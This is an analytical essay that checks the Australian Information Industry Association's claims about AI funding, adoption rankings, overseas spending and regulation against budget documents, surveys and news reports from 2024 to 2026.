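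This view has considerable merit. When a faulty system hurts someone, it often makes the news, but nobody reports on a patient who waits longer because a hospital did not buy the right software. The AIIA's May 2024 submission to the Senate described an experimental algorithm that cuts the time radiologists need to calculate organ volumes from 45 minutes per patient to under one minute. If tools like this work, delaying their use does harm, and a government that looks only at the harms of AI will probably be too cautious.

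### The May 2024 budget and the Senate inquiry

The federal budget of 14 May 2024 set aside $39.9 million for AI over five years. According to Information Age's *Profound disappointment over budget's AI funding*, this included $21.6 million for the National AI Centre and an advisory body, $15.7 million for analysis and policy work, including reviews of health, consumer and copyright law, and $2.6 million for work on national security risks.

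The AIIA (2024) called the sum negligible and complained that "not one dollar" would go to industry to grow Australian capability. Bush said the sector had suffered "years and years of lack of support" from successive governments.

The complaint was broadly right about new money. InnovationAus' *‘We will lose out’* also found no new industry funding for AI in the budget. But the AIIA left out earlier commitments. Jones's *Responsible AI gets $39.9 million in the federal budget* (2024) mentions one, the $102.2 million over five years that the 2023 budget set aside to help businesses with quantum technology and AI. The National AI Centre also does some work for industry. The Digital Industry Group, whose members include large companies with little need for grants, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, welcomed the budget's money for policy coordination.

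Later that month Bush told the Senate inquiry on adopting AI that Australians were "nervous and fearful" and that the government's "long public process" on regulation was not helping. He objected to the "massive amount of focus, time and energy" going into a regulatory model when the government could have been fostering innovation and finding gaps in Australian capability, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told*.

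### Australia's place in the adoption rankings

Dudley-Nicholson also reported that Bush told the inquiry Australia ranked second last in the world for deploying AI. In its written submission, the AIIA claimed only that Australia came second last of thirteen countries in a 2022 IBM index. Dudley-Nicholson did not quote Bush directly on the ranking, so the wording may be a shortened version of what he said.

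The narrower claim is accurate for deployment. In the survey that IBM (2022) commissioned, 24% of Australian respondents said their company had deployed AI, ahead of only South Korea at 22%. But the United States was at 25% and the United Kingdom at 26%. The pollsters questioned 500 people in each country, so a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. Australia was clearly behind China and India, where the figure was nearly 60%, but level with the United States and the United Kingdom, whose approach to AI regulation the AIIA preferred.

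A bigger problem for Bush's argument is that the survey took place in March and April 2022, more than a year before the government opened its consultation on AI rules, so the consultation cannot explain the result.

A newer edition had also been out for four months when Bush testified. IBM's *Data Suggests Growth in Enterprise Adoption of AI* (2024) put AI adoption in Australia at 29%, just ahead of Spain at 28% and France at 26%. Australia still ranked low, but it was no longer second last. The newer edition concentrated on large organisations, so the rise from 24% may not reflect much real growth in adoption.

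In 2022 IBM also asked companies what was holding them back from adopting AI. Worldwide, the most common answers were limited skills (34%), price (29%) and a lack of tools for building models (25%). Regulation was not among the top five. Asked about developing trustworthy and explainable AI, 56% named a lack of regulatory guidance from governments or industry as a barrier. These results support the AIIA's campaign on skills, but give little support to the idea that talk of regulation discourages companies. The AIIA's own survey of technology buyers, the Tech Index, offered some evidence for that idea. It found that chief information officers worried more about regulatory change than about competitors, although this seems to have meant regulation in general.

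The submission also overstated the likely gains. The AIIA wrote that the Productivity Commission had found AI could add $1 trillion to $4 trillion to the economy over the next decade. The Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia* quotes the government's 2023 discussion paper, which gave almost the same range but credited it to the consultancy McKinsey. That estimate covered all automation, not just AI.

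More recent figures are more favourable to Australia. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) reported that over a third of small and medium businesses had adopted AI, and that Australians ranked third in the world for use of Anthropic's Claude per head. The popularity of one product is weak evidence of how widely hospitals or factories use AI, but it does not suggest that Australians are too afraid to try it.

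### Spending in Canada and Singapore

The AIIA compared Australia's $39.9 million with $2.7 billion in Canada and $5 billion in Singapore. It gave no source for either foreign figure and did not say which currency it was using.

The Canadian figure is correct. The Prime Minister of Canada (2024) announced a package of C$2.4 billion, which DataGuidance's *Canada* (2024) converted to about US$1.7 billion. The Australian dollar was worth about 66 US cents at the time, making the package worth roughly A$2.6 billion, so the AIIA had probably just converted the sum. The money covers five years, as Australia's does, but The Logic (2024) reported that most of it, C$1.6 billion, comes only in 2027–28 and 2028–29.

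The Singaporean figure looks wrong. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) gave the amount as more than S$1 billion over five years in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore’s economic potential* (2024). Computer Weekly's *Singapore to invest S$1bn in AI over five years* (2024) put S$1 billion at US$744 million, or about A$1.1 billion, which is less than a quarter of the AIIA's figure. PwC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the same budget gave a further S$3 billion to a broader research plan. The AIIA may have included that money, but the total would still be only about A$4.5 billion.

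Even with the error corrected, Singapore's A$1.1 billion is about 28 times Australia's sum, and Singapore has less than a quarter of Australia's population.

The Canadian package is also awkward for Bush because it suggests that governments can invest heavily in industry and work on rules at the same time. It included C$50 million for an AI safety institute and C$5.1 million to enforce a proposed AI law. Canada therefore planned to spend about A$60 million on safety and enforcement, more than Australia's entire AI package.

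### Fear, trust and regulation

Under the heading "Technophobia", the AIIA argued in its submission that fear of AI was driving the proposals to regulate it, and blamed that fear partly on "sensational, and biased media coverage". As evidence, it said that by its own count "a prominent national broadcaster" had published four fear-based AI stories for every benefit-based one since the start of 2024.

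The AIIA did not name the broadcaster, give the number of stories or explain how it had sorted them. A report on an AI scam, for example, could count as a fear story or as useful consumer advice. Even a careful count would not show bias without some idea of a fair ratio. The AIIA also conceded that badly run government projects using AI or automated decisions had worsened the public's view of the technology, and "phobia" is a poor word for distrust based on such experience.

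The submission's proposals were more sensible than its account of the problem. The AIIA wanted government to hold itself to a higher standard in its use of AI. It proposed a digital academy for public servants, and completing it would be a condition of senior executive jobs by 2027. It also proposed a public body that would encourage people to try AI on low-risk tasks such as summarising meetings.

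In the trust survey that the AIIA itself had cited, only about a third of Australians thought current safeguards were enough, which is some evidence that weak rules are part of the problem. Trust also rose slightly between that survey and its 2025 edition, whereas it should have fallen if the long public process had frightened people. The survey cannot prove that weak rules cause distrust, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to call its rules inadequate.

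Good Ancestors, a group that campaigns for AI safety, argued in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) that an Australian safety institute would speed up adoption by addressing the public's concerns. Bush and the group agreed that trust mattered for adoption but disagreed about what was damaging it.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI Institute, agreed with Bush at the Senate inquiry that missing out was the biggest risk Australia faced. He wanted investment, saying that other leading economies were investing billions in AI research, but he also asked the government to consider a central AI regulator.

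Joe Longo, who chaired the corporate regulator ASIC, told the inquiry that ASIC had already taken an insurer to court over its use of AI in setting premiums, and that AI was helping offshore criminal gangs to launch scams. Dudley-Nicholson reported that Longo called for dedicated laws, but his quoted words were more tentative. He thought Australia might need more regulation, but "we just don't know what it looks like". His examples suggest that some of the public's worry was about things that had already happened.

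### The 2025–26 pre-budget submission

The AIIA made its largest funding request in its 2025–26 budget submission. It warned that Australia was becoming "a global laggard" in AI and asked for at least $150 million to start an AI Centre of Excellence, nearly four times the whole 2024 package. It also repeated the figures for Canada and Singapore, as Riley reported in *AIIA calls for Budget reset on AI research and adoption*.

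Industry would back the centre, which would do fundamental research and help turn it into products. The AIIA wanted it to sit outside the Australian Research Council (ARC), the main public funder of university research outside medicine. According to Financial Newswire's *Australia must invest in homegrown AI now or risk economic irrelevance*, the AIIA complained that the ARC's 2026 round of centre grants would fund no AI-focused projects, and that its process "omits any software-related technology and AI research".

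The complaint about the 2026 round may be fair, but the general claim is too broad. The ARC already had a Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, whose researchers had made a submission to the same Senate inquiry as the AIIA (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024), in *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*). As its name suggests, the centre studies how automated systems affect society, whereas the AIIA wanted money for what it called "creating AI", as distinct from using or customising it.

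That distinction fits poorly with the rest of the campaign. If Australia's main problem is slow adoption, most businesses need help using existing AI, and a research centre would reach them slowly, if at all. Walsh had told the Senate that Australia was ahead of some countries in AI research and needed to invest more in models, datasets and deployment. Trellis Data, an Australian AI developer that supported the submission, made the better argument for the centre when it said that the country could not always rely on foreign AI that it did not control.

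Several of the AIIA's other requests dealt more directly with AI adoption. It wanted the government to release public datasets with personal details removed, modernise government computer systems, and pay for digital cadetships and training to help workers change jobs. Releasing the data could be relatively cheap because the government already holds it, but people in a dataset can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed.

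### How this fits with the call for guardrails

In September 2024, less than four months after he told senators that the regulatory process was adding to fear, Bush asked the government to enact mandatory guardrails as quickly as possible. The two positions can be consistent, since in May he had objected partly to how long the process was taking, and the AIIA's submission that month supported regulating a narrow set of high-risk uses. If a short law had passed quickly, companies would have known what rules applied to them and ministers could have moved on to funding.

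The AIIA's message may also have changed with its audience. In January 2024, when it welcomed the government's framework, it cited public demand for guardrails as a reason to have them. In May, just after a disappointing budget, it told a committee on adoption that the proposals were the result of technophobia. When it asked Treasury for money the following year, it argued that the long process of designing regulation had dampened adoption.

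The AIIA fairly consistently wanted narrow rules but was much less consistent about how soon it wanted them. The October 2024 submission, which warned against rushing, is the hardest to reconcile with a wish for speed.

### Funding since March 2025

The March 2025 budget contained no significant new investment in AI and did not fund the $150 million centre. Riley noted in *Budget 2025* (2025) that the government had still not set up the AI advisory body it had funded the previous May. Other groups shared the AIIA's disappointment. Industry groups broadly agreed in InnovationAus' *A Budget with ‘no clear ambition’ on AI* that the budget was a missed opportunity, and the Australian Academy of Science complained in *2025–26 Federal Budget* that the budget contained nothing to secure the country's supercomputers.

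Bush had left the AIIA by the time the government published its National AI Plan in December 2025. The plan, which relied on existing laws instead of the guardrails, listed more than $460 million in existing funding for AI, including the $39.9 million that the AIIA had called negligible in 2024. The largest part, over $362 million, was research grants from the ARC, two medical research funders and the Cooperative Research Centres, a program that funds partnerships between companies and researchers. The plan does not give the ARC's share, but the total makes it harder to argue that Australia had spent almost nothing on AI. Little of the money went directly to adoption; $17 million was for a program to help smaller businesses use AI.

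Science & Technology Australia, which represents scientists, called the listed investments "a drop in the ocean" compared with other countries' spending, according to techpartner.news' *National AI Plan introduced by govt, industry supportive of roadmap*. The government did say it would explore opening more public datasets for training AI, as the AIIA had asked, and promised an "AI Accelerator" round of Cooperative Research Centre grants.

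The May 2026 budget put up to $70 million into that round, less than half of what the AIIA had wanted for its centre. The design is similar in some ways, since the grants go to partnerships of companies and researchers and do not come from the ARC, but there is no evidence that it was modelled on the AIIA's proposal. The budget also made the tax incentive for research and development more generous, which the government expects to increase research by young firms by about $400 million a year. The AIIA's *Federal Budget Analysis 2026/27* welcomed both measures but called the $70 million "modest". It complained that government was investing in the use of digital tools and not in the capacity to build them.

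### The agenda under Whitelock

Whitelock has kept much of Bush's agenda. The AIIA still compares Australia's spending unfavourably with other countries' and wants public money for Australian AI, but its main request has changed from a research centre to an AI Infrastructure Investment Fund. The association wants government to treat AI as economic infrastructure in the same category as fuel reserves, which received $14.8 billion in the 2026 budget.

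Under Bush, the AIIA asked for cadetships and training. Skills have since become more prominent in its advocacy. In October 2025 the AIIA (2025) quoted Whitelock as saying that migration must "complement, not substitute" the training of local workers, and by May 2026 the association was planning a proposal for a National Digital Skills Strategy. It also wanted changes to government purchasing so that small Australian firms could compete with global vendors, although its members include those vendors.

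Neither document blames public fear or the media for slow adoption. Whitelock asked for "smart regulation" in October 2025, but by May 2026 the government had dropped the guardrails and the AIIA's budget analysis contained little about AI rules. In it, the AIIA listed the lack of a national AI strategy as a major gap, though it acknowledged the National AI Plan in the same section. It also noted that Australia still had no minister for the digital economy, a post it had been requesting since Bush was its head of policy.
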